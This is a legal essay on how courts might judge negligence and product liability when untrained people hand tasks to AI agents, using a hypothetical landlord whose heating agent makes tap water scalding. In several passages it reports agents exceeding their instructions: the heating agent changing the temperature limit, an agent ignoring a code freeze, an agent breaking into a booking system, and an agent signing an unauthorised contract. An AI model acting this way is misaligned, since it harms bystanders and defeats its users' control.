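In the English case of *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), a farmer stacked hay near his neighbour's cottages and ignored repeated warnings. The stack caught fire and the cottages burned down. His lawyers argued that he had followed his own best judgment. The judges rejected that test because it would be "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual" (reprinted in Open Casebook's *The Modern Negligence Standard*). The modern American standard is in section 283 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential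 summary of case law by the American Law Institute. Unless the defendant is a child, the standard is that of a reasonable person in like circumstances.

The best-known English case on inexperience is *Nettleship v Weston* (1971). Mr Nettleship was teaching his friend Mrs Weston to drive when she failed to straighten the wheel after a bend and hit a lamp post, fracturing his knee. The Court of Appeal held her to the standard of a competent, qualified driver, even though he knew she was a beginner. According to Malcomson, one of the judges, Lord Justice Megaw, preferred certainty to a "fluctuating standard". The court also halved Mr Nettleship's damages because he was partly at fault.

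In 1986 the High Court of Australia decided that a learner driver owed a supervising passenger only the care expected of an inexperienced driver. It abandoned that rule in *Imbree v McNeilly* (2008), and Chief Justice Gleeson gave a practical reason. Four lower-court judges had tried to work out how much of the accident was due to inexperience and how much to ordinary carelessness, and they had reached four different results. A court that tried to define the "reasonable novice" user of an AI agent would have the same trouble, since one novice may have run agents for a year and another for an afternoon.

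English courts apply the rule even to people who cannot help their condition. In *Dunnage v Randall and Another* (2015), the Court of Appeal refused to lower the standard for a mentally ill man who set himself on fire, injuring a relative who tried to stop him.

English judges sometimes relax the standard of care. Donal Nolan's *Varying the Standard of Care in Negligence* (2013) defends this as a useful technique in some types of case and cites examples that judges already accept. They judge children by the standard expected of children, and they consider a landowner's means and physical abilities when a natural hazard, such as a slipping hillside, threatens a neighbour. But the landowner did nothing to create that hazard, whereas the landlord chose to connect an agent to the boiler. The exception for natural hazards therefore gives little support to a user who started the activity that caused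 the harm.

### Household repairs and pierced ears

*Wells v Cooper*, which the English Court of Appeal decided in 1958, is a better comparison than driving for many users of agents, because driving requires a licence and most household jobs do not. A householder fitted a new handle to his back door, at the top of some steps. A visitor pulled the door shut, the handle came off and he fell. The court held the householder to the standard of a reasonably competent carpenter doing that kind of small domestic job, whatever his own ability, but not to that of a professional working under contract. The householder won because a competent carpenter might also have thought the screws were long enough.

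Readers still disagree about how demanding this test is. tutor2u's *Wells v Cooper (1954)*, a student guide that misdates the case, compares the householder with a reasonably competent amateur. The Irish Court of Appeal took a stricter view in *Newman v Cogan*. A farmer had replaced the glass in his own door with ordinary window glass. Years later his son tripped and went through it, and the son's partner lost an eye to a shard. The trial judge thought it artificial to expect a householder to know the technical standards in building regulations. Irish Legal News' *Court of Appeal* reports that the appeal judges reversed him because no reasonably competent tradesman would have used anything but safety glass. The parties had agreed damages of €200,000 in advance. Fieldfisher's *DIYers beware* concludes that a homeowner cannot defend such a claim by pleading a lack of knowledge or ability.

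The farmer lost even though, like the landlord, he probably had no idea that he had chosen wrongly. Ordinary glass and safety glass look alike to an untrained eye.

The English Court of Appeal has also said that the standard depends on the type of activity, not the type of person. The trade magazine *Building* reports a 2005 decision about a man who was building a conservatory and left a rafter held by one finger-tightened screw. The rafter fell and injured the customer's eye. The trial judge had excused him because he was a general labourer, but the appeal judges asked what a reasonably skilled DIY enthusiast building a conservatory would have done, and found him wholly responsible. That test still allowed for the fact that amateurs build conservatories. *Newman* is harsher, but it is an Irish decision, which English courts may consider without having to follow.

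*Philips v William Whiteley Ltd* (1938) is a more helpful precedent for non-experts. A jeweller pierced a woman's ears, and she later developed an abscess. The judge did not expect a jeweller to take the precautions that a surgeon would. He said that a customer who wanted a surgeon's skill "must go to a surgeon". The jeweller had taken reasonable steps to disinfect his instruments, and the woman had not proved that the infection entered during the piercing.

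The decision is consistent with *Nettleship* once the activity is clear. Jewellers commonly pierced ears and had a recognised way of doing it safely, and the customer knew she was dealing with a jeweller. The tenant, by contrast, never chose to have an amateur set the water temperature, and landlords have no recognised amateur method for doing so. A closer parallel to the jeweller's customer is someone who pays a friend to build a website with a coding agent, knowing that the friend cannot program.

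### When taking on the task is the fault

A person without the necessary skill can be at fault for a mistake made during an activity, as a learner driver might be, or for attempting the activity at all. In *Imbree*, Chief Justice Gleeson wrote that if an activity requires skill to be safe, undertaking it without that skill "may itself be a form of negligence". The judges in *Wells v Cooper* similarly said that some household work is so specialised, and so dangerous if done badly, that the householder must bring in an expert.

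Section 299 of the American Restatement states the rule more exactly. An act may be negligent if someone does it without the competence that a reasonable person in their position would recognise as necessary to avoid an unreasonable risk to others. Under this rule, the claimant would have to show that an ordinary landlord would have realised the job called for an engineer, not merely that the landlord lacked an engineer's knowledge.

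Section 299A covers people who offer services in a profession or trade. It requires them to have the skill and knowledge that members in good standing normally have in similar communities, unless they say they have more or less. A person who uses an agent to draft wills and sells them as a will-writer would probably face the ordinary standard of that trade, while someone who drafts a will for a cousin and says plainly that software wrote it would not. The landlord did not offer engineering services, so section 299A would not apply to the heating.

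Delegation to an agent complicates section 299, because the user can reply that the agent supplied the missing competence, and sometimes that will be true. A person who cannot translate Polish is not careless merely for asking a good translation system to translate a shop sign. The reply is weaker if the danger depends on facts the agent cannot see, such as the old joint in the landlord's pipes, or if the user's only reason to think the agent is competent is that it accepted the job.

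American courts often describe reasonable care with a formula from the judge Learned Hand. A person is careless if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L. Suppose an engineer would have charged the landlord 300 pounds to look over the system first. The accident cost 250,000 pounds, so skipping the visit was careless if the chance of such an accident was greater than 300 ÷ 250,000, or about one in 830. Nobody knows the probability, and English judges weigh the same factors without doing the sum. A cheaper precaution was to keep the agent away from the hot-water setting. That would have cost the landlord only part of the savings, so even a much smaller risk would have justified it.

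Htin objects that the burden of taking precautions (B) can become practically infinite when a person has to verify results that no human can check. This is a good objection to blaming users for poor monitoring, but it does not apply to a decision about which controls to connect.

### Tool, employee or independent contractor

Courts usually approach a new kind of helper by comparing it with an old one. The three obvious comparisons lead to different results for the same landlord.

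| If a court treats the agent as | The user pays when | Result for the landlord |
|---|---|---|
| A tool | The user was personally careless in choosing, setting up or using it | Depends on what the landlord permitted and could have known |
| An employee | The agent did something in the course of its job that would be a wrong if a person did it | Pays, even after taking every reasonable care |
| An independent contractor | The user chose the contractor carelessly, or ignored a fault that a lay person would have noticed | Pays nothing in negligence if the choice was sensible and nothing looked wrong |

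The tool comparison is closest to current practice. Shrestha's *Nature, Nurture, or Neither?* summarises the American position that people must act reasonably even when machines help them, so a driver who speeds and crashes cannot blame the carmaker. Shrestha thinks this works for machines that follow programmed rules but not for AI that acts on its own judgment, since neither the maker nor the user designed the particular act. For those cases, Shrestha proposes a balancing test in which a court first decides whether the harm came from the AI's independent judgment, then weighs whether the manufacturer or the user had more influence on that judgment. In the landlord's case, the firm's standing instructions and the model's training would probably outweigh one sentence about costs. But "influence" is vague, and a user who gave an agent no guidance might escape liability because they had so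 little influence.

The comparison with an employee is the worst for users, because an English employer is liable for a wrong by a member of staff even if the employer was not careless. Devereux Chambers' *Liability update 2016* (2016) describes the test at that time as whether the wrong was closely enough connected with the "field of activities" the employer had assigned. The UK Supreme Court restated the test in 2023, but still requires a close connection with authorised work. Changing a temperature limit to save money was the job the landlord gave the agent. But the comparison fails in England if the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce is right about vicarious liability, because an employer is vicariously liable only for a wrong that somebody else committed, and an AI system has no legal duties to breach.

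The landlord has the best chance of avoiding liability if the agent is compared to an independent contractor. In *Haseldine v Daw* (1941), a lift in an English block of flats fell and injured a visitor. The Court of Appeal found that the building's landlord had done enough by employing competent lift engineers. A landlord with no technical skill could not rely on his own judgment, so his duty was to obtain good technical advice and follow it. A headnote on lawreports.nz gives the same rule from a New Zealand appeal decided in 1958, adding that the jury should ask whether the occupier chose the contractor, supervised the work and inspected the result with the care expected of lay people. The rule also covers builders who subcontract part of a job. In *D F Estates Ltd and others v Church Commissioners for England*, an English appeal over defective plaster reported in Estates Gazette, the main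 contractors owed the occupants no further duty because they had employed competent subcontractors.

I would expect a landlord's lawyer to rely heavily on *Haseldine*, but an AI agent lacks the feature that makes the rule fair.

The injured visitor in *Haseldine* could still sue the lift engineers, and he won. An agent cannot be sued, so the comparison works best when a company accepts responsibility for the work as an engineer would, and less well when it sells a subscription and disclaims responsibility for the results.

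Legal scholars have tried to avoid choosing among these comparisons. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, start from the fact that current AI agents do not have intentions as humans do. They would judge the agent's conduct by objective standards, such as reasonable care, and hold the people who build and use it responsible. Their guiding principle is that replacing a human agent with an artificial one should not reduce the care a person owes. Applied strictly, this principle would put the user in nearly the same legal position as an employer.

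Kolt uses the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, mainly to find out where delegation goes wrong. He does not treat an AI agent as a legal agent in the full sense. In American law, a legal agent must consent to act for the principal and accept the principal's control. He also doubts that the usual ways of controlling a human agent, such as incentives, monitoring and enforcement, will work on systems that make uninterpretable decisions very quickly. This weakens the comparison with an employee, because one reason for holding employers liable is that they can train, discipline and dismiss their staff.

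*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) would let courts attribute an agent's conduct to people or companies without making the agent a legal person. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes a legal fiction for the same purpose, tracing culpability through a system that is not itself culpable. Neither settles whether an unskilled user or a company should be held responsible.

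For now, the tool comparison is the safest guide to how an English court would treat the landlord. Courts can still use the contractor cases to decide what a careful lay person does when handing over technical work.

### What a careful lay user does

A lay user choosing an agent should find out whether it is meant for the job, which they can do by reading reviews, certification and the seller's description. A landlord who buys a product sold for controlling boilers in blocks of flats has taken more care than one who connects a general-purpose assistant because it was free. If the seller said that no engineer was needed, the user has a good answer to the claim that they chose badly, and the court will turn its attention to the seller.

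A careful user states the limits that an ordinary person would think of, such as "Do not change the hot water", which takes no engineering knowledge. An agent may ignore such an order, as Jason Lemkin's did when he repeatedly declared a code freeze, and a non-expert who gave the order clearly bears little blame on this point. Permissions matter more, because a user doesn't need to forbid changes to a control that the agent can't reach. A court could fairly expect a user to read a settings page written in plain language, but not to know that "write access to DHW parameters" lets the agent change the temperature of the tap water.

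Whether a lay person has adequately checked the finished work is harder to judge. English courts expect lay people to make the checks that need no special knowledge. In *Woodward v Mayor of Hastings* (1945), a pupil slipped on a school step that a cleaner had left icy. The school's managers could not rely on the cleaner as the landlord in *Haseldine* had relied on his lift engineers, because anyone can see whether a step is safe. Nearly Legal's *Shut that undemised door* (2012) reports a case in which the Court of Appeal was equally strict with a landlord. English statute protects an occupier who reasonably entrusts work to a competent contractor, but this landlord was personally negligent for failing to correct a door's self-closing mechanism or tell the builder to fit a temporary handle.

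By that reasoning, the landlord should have run a tap after the agent's first week of changes, which would have revealed the scalding water, but nobody without training could have found the weak joint in the pipes.

A user might also argue that nearly everyone approves whatever an agent proposes, since users of Anthropic's coding agent accept more than 90% of its prompts. *The Professional Standard of Care* (Harder, 2022) explains that UK courts give common practice substantial weight, but a judge may still find the whole practice careless. The evidence on how poorly people supervise agents makes such a finding less likely when the user approved a routine prompt than when the prompt plainly mentioned a danger.

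### Invented cases in court papers

Courts have already judged many people without lawyers who relied on an AI system's work without checking it and filed documents citing cases that do not exist. These disputes are about duties to the court, not negligence, and the penalty is usually a payment or a lost argument. They are still the best available evidence of how judges react when non-experts say they did not know what an AI system could do.

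The formal standard makes little allowance for lay people. Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires anyone who signs a court paper, lawyer or not, to make a reasonable inquiry first, though the committee that drafted the 1983 version noted that judges could consider the special circumstances of people representing themselves. In England, the Supreme Court held in *Barton v Wright Hassall* (2018) that lacking a lawyer does not usually justify a lower standard of compliance with court rules.

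Judges in the United States and Canada have ordered self-represented people to pay for filing invented cases. In *Kruse v Karlen* (2024), 22 of the 24 cases in a self-represented man's brief were fictitious. He said he had paid an online consultant, who claimed to be a lawyer, a tiny fraction of a lawyer's fee and had not known that the consultant would use AI. The Missouri appeal court ordered him to pay $10,000 towards his opponent's legal fees. His excuse was close to the defence of having hired a contractor, and it failed because he had signed and filed the brief himself. In April 2025, in *Ferris v Amazon.com Services*, a federal judge in Mississippi ordered a self-represented claimant to pay Amazon's costs of dealing with the invented cases he had filed. In October 2025 a Quebec judge ordered a self-represented 74-year-old man to pay 5,000 Canadian dollars.

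English judges have been gentler with lay people than with lawyers. In *Olsen v Finansiel Stabilitet* (January 2025), a High Court judge decided, with some reluctance, not to pursue contempt proceedings against two people without lawyers who had relied on a case that did not exist. In *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, which the High Court dealt with in June 2025, 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The client had done the research himself, partly with AI tools, and his solicitor had used it without checking. The judges thought it extraordinary that a lawyer had relied on his client for legal research, and referred the solicitor to his regulator. The client had apologised, and the court mainly criticised the solicitor.

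These decisions are closer to the step in *Woodward* than to the lift in *Haseldine*. Anyone can type the name of a case into a free database to see whether it exists, but it takes training to tell whether a real case supports an argument. A British tax tribunal was more lenient about the second kind of mistake in *Zzaman v HMRC* (2025). It rejected a taxpayer's AI-assisted argument, which cited genuine cases that did not help him, but did not blame him for using AI.

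### Contracts an agent makes

A user may also have to pay for something the agent bought. Suppose the landlord's agent, still looking for savings, signs the block up to a two-year electricity tariff that turns out to be expensive. The supplier will ask the landlord to honour the contract and does not need to prove that anyone was careless.

In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act provides that "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual reviewed what they did. According to Mukherjee and Chang, 49 states have adopted the Act, and New York has its own version. A federal statute adds that the agent's action must be legally attributable to the person being bound. If the landlord set up the agent and gave it a payment account, that should not be hard to show.

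English law reaches a similar result through ordinary contract rules. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), the Court of Appeal readily found a contract between a motorist and the owner of an automatic ticket machine. English judges ask how a party's conduct would look to a reasonable person on the other side, and an agent that fills in an order form with the landlord's account details looks like the landlord placing an order. Inexperience does not help the landlord, because a person who signs a contract is normally bound by it even if they haven't read or understood it.

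A human agent binds the person they act for only within their authority, and Kolt lists scholars who have debated since the 1990s how such rules apply to computers. The landlord might argue that the AI agent had no authority to sign a two-year deal, but a private limit is unlikely to help a user if the supplier had no way of knowing about it. But if the agent had written to the supplier that it could agree to no more than twelve months, the supplier could hardly claim to have been misled.

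A user can escape a contract for mistake only in narrow circumstances. English law does not let a seller enforce a deal if it knew the buyer was mistaken about the terms. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered how this works when computer programs trade with each other, after a fault on a trading platform led to cryptocurrency sales at about 250 times the market price. Because the programs were deterministic, the majority looked at what the programmer had known and intended when writing them, found no knowledge of the mistake, and let the trades stand. That method is harder to apply to a language-model agent, whose developer did not write the rule that produced the purchase.

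A private consumer in the UK can cancel many online purchases within 14 days, which would reverse some of an agent's worst purchases. The landlord is buying for a business and normally has no such right. The landlord can still claim against the building-software firm for selling an agent that exceeded its instructions, subject to the cap in the firm's terms.

### Crimes that nobody intended

Criminal law works differently because most serious offences require a guilty mind, or *mens rea*. *Law-Following AI* (2025) warns that agents will increasingly be able to do things that would be illegal if a person did them. An agent has no mind in the legal sense, so a prosecutor has to show that the user had a guilty mind.

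An Australian user's agent allegedly hacked a fitness class's booking system. In England, the likely offence would be unauthorised access under the Computer Misuse Act 1990. The prosecutor would have to prove that the user intended to secure access to the system and knew that the access was unauthorised. A request for a place in the class proves neither. The result would change if the agent had first reported that it could get in only by breaking into the system, and the user had told it to go ahead.

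A person who did not intend harm may still have been reckless. In England, this means they were aware of a risk and unreasonably took it, so a user who never thought of the risk is not reckless, however foolish that was. The Model Penal Code, which many American states have drawn on, also generally requires at least recklessness unless an offence is defined otherwise. A non-expert's ignorance of the risk is therefore often a good defence to a criminal charge, though it is a poor one in negligence.

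Lack of skill does not protect a person who deliberately uses an agent to commit a crime. English law has long treated someone who acts through an innocent helper, such as a young child sent to steal, as the offender. The same approach should apply to a user who tells an agent to send fraudulent invoices.

Some offences do not depend on a guilty mind. *Imbree* cites Lord Denning's remark in *Nettleship* that a learner's "incompetent best" is no defence to a driving charge. British health and safety law makes it an offence for an employer to expose members of the public to risks that it could reasonably have prevented. A landlord who employs staff might face that charge over the hot water. If the tenant had died, prosecutors could also consider gross negligence manslaughter, but they would need to prove a serious and obvious risk of death and a failure bad enough to be criminal. One unexplained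 temperature setting would probably fall well short of that standard.

Ayres and Balkin address the missing intention by relying on objective standards. Gervais and Nay would use a set of factors to decide when a court may treat an agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. Both ideas are easier to accept when the result is compensation than when it is prison. Jailing the landlord for a purpose a court had attributed to software would punish someone who never had that purpose.

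### Would a strict standard discourage useful delegation?

If the law holds users to the standard of a competent engineer, some will stop using agents for work that agents do well. A small landlord who cannot afford an engineer may leave an inefficient boiler alone, and the tenants will pay higher bills. A person who cannot afford a lawyer may give up a good claim. The loss is greatest where the agent is safer than the user working alone, because a user who gives up the agent will often do the job by hand.

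English law already has some room for this concern. Under the Compensation Act 2006, a court deciding whether a defendant should have taken a precaution may consider whether requiring it would discourage a desirable activity. Nolan goes further and argues that a modified standard can sometimes strike a better balance. For instance, a legislature could make users liable only for gross carelessness, as many American states do for people who give emergency medical help.

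But a lower standard would leave the same loss with the tenant, who did not choose the agent and received none of the savings. The landlord also acted mainly to cut costs, whereas an emergency helper acts for the injured person's benefit. Holding users to the standard of a competent person is not strict liability, since a user who meets that standard is not liable in negligence.

The reply is weaker when defendants are uninsured. In *Imbree*, where the damages came to more than nine million Australian dollars, Chief Justice Gleeson observed that few people would dare to drive without affordable insurance. Motorists can live with a demanding standard because they must all be insured, but users of AI agents have no such scheme. Building describes a homeowner who did his own building work, was sued by an injured man and pleaded that he had no property insurance and no money. A strict standard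 does little for the victim of such a defendant, and it can ruin the defendant over one bad decision.

The better compromise is to hold lay people to a high standard for the decisions they can make, without demanding expert supervision they cannot provide. Anyone can run a tap or decide what the agent may touch, but not everyone can follow a stream of technical prompts. This compromise is hard to reconcile with *Newman v Cogan*, where the farmer could not have seen that the glass was wrong. The difference is that he selected and fitted the glass himself, while the landlord's agent chose the temperature. A court could reasonably reject that distinction on the ground that the landlord should not be better off for having been less involved.

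### The landlord's position

The tenant has the stronger claim in negligence. Every adult knows that hot water in a home can scald, and a professional landlord should consider that risk before letting any system change the water temperature. If the setup page clearly stated that the agent could raise the temperature, a court would very probably find the landlord careless for agreeing without asking an engineer. An earlier complaint from a tenant would make that finding almost certain.

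Suppose instead that the firm had switched on access to the hot water by default, described that access only in technical terms and advertised the product as suitable for landlords without an engineer. A court could then find no fault in the landlord's choice of product or instruction, because the product was sold for that task. The only remaining criticism would be that the landlord did not test the taps, and that criticism fails if the injury happened on the first morning.

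The shop's claim depends much more on what the court thinks the landlord was doing. If the landlord was altering a heating system, *Wells* and *Newman* point to the standard of a competent heating engineer, who would have looked at the pipes. If the landlord was handing technical work to a supplier that seemed suitable, *Haseldine* points to the care of a sensible lay person, who would not have known that heat could break an old joint. No English court has yet decided which description fits someone using an AI agent.

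## Judging the developer: when an agent offered to unskilled people is a defective product

A court may well decide that the landlord took as much care as a lay person could. The tenant and the shop would then have to claim against the companies behind the agent. Product liability suits these claims because the test is whether the product was unsafe, and that depends partly on who its maker expects to use it.

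Under product law, the heating agent has two makers. The building-software firm made the finished product, and the model company (the developer) made its most important component. Either may be liable for a defect.

### Is an agent a product?

American product liability law developed around physical goods. The Restatement (Second) of Torts lists a car, a chair and a water heater as examples of products. The later Restatement (Third) defines a product as tangible property but also covers other things, such as electricity, when people buy and use them in much the same way. Judges have generally refused to treat ideas, words and pictures as products, so people who sued over a killing they blamed on a video game have lost.

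The best-known decision on AI is *Garcia v Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in 2024. He had been talking to invented characters on Character.AI, a chatbot app. The company argued that it supplied a service. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, decided that the app was a product for the purposes of Garcia's complaints about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages or let them block indecent content, but that the ideas and expressions in the conversations were not. She relied partly on a Florida case about the ride-hailing company Lyft, whose app had allegedly distracted a driver who then hit someone.

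Her ruling only allowed the claim to go ahead. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 and the court dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case. Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling matters. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for practitioners, treats the ruling as a sign that courts will examine the design of AI systems as they already examine social media features. A defence-side article, Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, describes the product question as still open and notes that American courts have adopted no general theory of when AI is defective.

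Whether ChatGPT is a product is still disputed in California. The California Superior Court's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) groups at least nine suits against OpenAI, but OpenAI's own filings describe ChatGPT in other terms, according to the National Law Review. A claimant can also win on negligence without product liability. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports that a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026 for designing addictive features, in a case where the court had refused to extend product liability to social media.

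An agent should be easier to classify as a product than a chatbot. Classification was difficult in Garcia because the harm came through words, whereas the heating agent raised a limit on a boiler, which expresses no idea. The makers' better argument is that the agent provides a professional service, as an engineer would, and American courts do not normally apply strict product liability to such services. But no engineer provides this service, and the firm sells the same software to every customer without looking at the building.

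The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) settles most of this argument by defining "product" to include software. Its recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, extend this to AI systems, including those that customers reach through the cloud by subscription. The recitals exclude information as such, like the text of an e-book, so a dispute over a chatbot's bad advice could still raise the American problem, though a dispute over a changed temperature limit should not.

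The new rules cover products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write them into national law. Many were late, and in June only about a third had published draft bills, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). In August, Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues were still updating the list of national measures in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025). A directive does not by itself let one private party sue another, so a victim in a late state would have to rely on the old national law, which judges must read in line with the Directive as far as the law's wording allows.

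Great Britain still has the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which probably does not cover online subscriptions. The Law Commission began reviewing the Act in 2025 and planned to consult the public in the second half of 2026, so any new statute is some way off. Northern Ireland, because of its post-Brexit arrangements with the EU, has to implement the Directive by the same deadline, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. A tenant in Belfast could therefore soon have a claim that a tenant in Birmingham lacks.

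### Designing for someone who cannot judge the result

A claimant must next prove a defect. In American law, a manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a crack in a bottle. This definition fits AI agents poorly, because every customer's agent runs on the same model and the design usually allows even its odd decisions. Most claims against AI companies therefore allege an unsafe design or a missing warning.

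Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a reasonably foreseeable way. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the parents in *Raine v OpenAI*, whose 16-year-old son killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, plead their case under this test. The test favours unskilled users because it judges the product by the landlord's expectations rather than an engineer's.

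But ordinary consumers have no expectations on some points. In *Soule v General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court limited the consumer expectations test to cases where jurors know from everyday experience how safe a product should be. Everyone expects heating software not to make the tap water dangerous, but hardly anyone has a view on how an old pipe joint should respond to hotter water, so the shop would need another test.

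That test weighs the risks of the design against its benefits. Most American states that use it require the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk. In California, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

For the heating agent, the obvious alternative is a lock, ordinary software that won't raise the tank above 60 degrees, the usual British storage temperature, unless an engineer has approved the change. Suppose the lock costs 40,000 pounds to build, or four pounds for each of the firm's 10,000 customers, and also costs each customer ten pounds in lost savings. The total is 14 pounds per customer, so the lock is worth adding if the chance of a 250,000-pound accident is greater than 14 ÷ 250,000, or about one in 18,000 per customer. The landlord's 300-pound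 engineer was worth hiring only if the chance was above one in 830. A precaution that is too expensive to make sense for any single user may be worthwhile for a maker, which pays for it once.

European courts treat any product as defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The Directive lists circumstances for judges to consider, including how the maker presented the product, its reasonably foreseeable use, its ability to learn after sale and the particular needs of the group it is meant for. A claimant does not have to prove that a safer alternative existed, although a cheap one would be strong evidence of a defect. A better product on the market is not enough on its own to make an older one defective. The British Act's test is similar but shorter and is based on what "persons generally are entitled to expect".

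The claim also depends on what counts as foreseeable use. American and European makers must allow for predictable misuse as well as the use the manual describes. The European recitals mention a machine operator who loses concentration, which comes close to automation complacency. After Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, a maker that relies on the user's approval can hardly argue that an inattentive click was unforeseeable.

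A user can still use an agent in a way its maker could not have been expected to predict. If the landlord had bought a travel-booking agent and paid a friend to connect it to the boiler, the agent's maker would have a good defence.

### Warnings when no expert stands in between

A useful warning tells someone who can act on it what the danger is and how to avoid it. The landlord's warning might read: "This agent can make tap water hot enough to burn. Ask a heating engineer to check your taps and pipes before you allow this."

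Claims about warnings often fail on causation. Under the Florida law that applied in *Garcia*, a user who did not read the warning cannot claim that its wording caused the injury. A maker could use the evidence on approval fatigue to argue that the landlord would have clicked through any warning. Some American states, however, presume that a user would have followed an adequate warning unless the maker shows otherwise.

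The same evidence also shows why a warning is a poor substitute for a safeguard that blocks dangerous actions. Under the Directive's recitals, listing every possible danger does not make an otherwise defective product safe.

Two American doctrines relax the duty to warn when an intermediary or the user already has the relevant skill. Under the learned-intermediary doctrine, a drug company normally needs to warn only the prescribing doctor, who knows the patient and can weigh the risks. The sophisticated-user doctrine applies to users who already know, or should know, about a product's danger. In *Johnson v American Standard* (2008), a certified heating and cooling technician sued because nobody had warned him that heating a refrigerant could release a toxic gas. The California Supreme Court ruled against him because people trained in his trade could be expected to know of the danger.

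The landlord has no such training, so the reasoning of *Johnson* favours the tenant. Courts have also refused to apply the learned-intermediary doctrine when no doctor was exercising judgment. In *Davis v Wyeth* (1968), a man caught polio after taking a vaccine at a mass clinic, and an American appeal court required the manufacturer to make sure warnings reached the people taking it. In *Perez v Wyeth* (1999), the New Jersey Supreme Court held that a company that had advertised a contraceptive directly to women could not rely only on warnings to their doctors.

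The case is even stronger when a company advertises its agent as a way to manage without an expert. The company cannot rely on an engineer's caution, because it told the landlord not to hire one. It has to provide the protection the engineer would have supplied, through the product itself or very plain warnings.

People are already suing over AI advice that they followed in place of an expert's. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man who says the chatbot's advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. The maker of the epilepsy drug could argue that the doctor who prescribed it was responsible. OpenAI has no prescribing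 doctor to hold responsible, but it can argue that both patients knew they were not talking to a doctor.

A supplier of components can sometimes rely on its customer's expertise. In *Webb v Special Electric* (2016), the California Supreme Court accepted that a supplier may meet its duty to warn by warning a knowledgeable buyer, or by selling to one it knows is aware of the danger, if it actually and reasonably relies on that buyer to warn users. The model company could use this reasoning against the tenant, because a building-software firm should know the dangers of hot water. The defence is weaker for dangers in the model itself, such as a tendency to ignore written limits, because the model company knows far more about them than the firm does.

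### Two bills in the US Senate

Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act, or RISE Act, in June 2025. It would protect AI developers from civil claims when a learned professional, such as a doctor, lawyer or engineer, uses their system to serve a client. To qualify, the developer would have to publish information about the model and its instructions, document its known failures and keep that material up to date. The protection would not cover recklessness or fraud.

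The bill in effect turns the learned intermediary doctrine into a statutory protection for developers. If an engineer had used the agent to set up the landlord's heating, the engineer would be responsible for the result and the developer would not. Since the landlord used it alone, the bill would not protect the developer. This would give companies a reason to offer their riskiest features only to professionals. The bill relies on professionals to catch the system's errors, but the studies in which doctors failed to improve on an AI's diagnoses make it doubtful that they will.

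Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley took the opposite approach later in 2025. Their bill, the *AI LEAD Act*, would make an AI system a product, settling the question *Garcia* left open. A claimant could sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, breach of an express promise about the product, or selling it in an unreasonably dangerous condition. The developer would be strictly liable on the last ground. A claimant alleging careless design would normally have to prove that a reasonable alternative existed, unless the design was manifestly unreasonable. A court could also infer a defect from the accident itself if accidents of that kind usually result from defects.

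The bill's duty to warn takes account of users' lack of skill. A warning would have to suit the ordinary knowledge of an ordinary user, and the developer would not need to mention a danger obvious to such a person. Any landlord knows that very hot water burns, but it is not obvious that an agent told to save money will make the water hotter. If a developer did not state what its system was for, a court would infer the intended use from the market the developer targeted.

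The bill is less careful about users. It defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system for personal or commercial purposes, which includes the landlord. A deployer would normally be liable as a developer only after substantially modifying the system or deliberately misusing it. But if the developer were insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the victim could sue the deployer instead. Read literally, that clause could make the landlord liable for the design of a model built by a bankrupt company.

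Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) would reject both bills. He argues that general rules such as negligence have handled earlier technologies well, while statutes written for one technology tend to become outdated and favour large companies that can influence their wording. The literal reading of the deployer clause supports his worry about drafting. But general rules develop only when courts decide cases, and *Garcia* settled before a court could decide whether the app was defective.

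Neither bill is law. Unless Congress passes them first, both will lapse when its current session ends in early January 2027.

### Proving a defect, and the losses the Directive leaves out

The tenant knows that the water was hot, but the firm holds the log that explains why. Under the Directive, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present technical evidence, such as a long computer log, in a form that people can understand.

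The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But the court must presume a defect if the company withholds evidence it was ordered to disclose, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court must presume that it caused any damage typical of such a defect.

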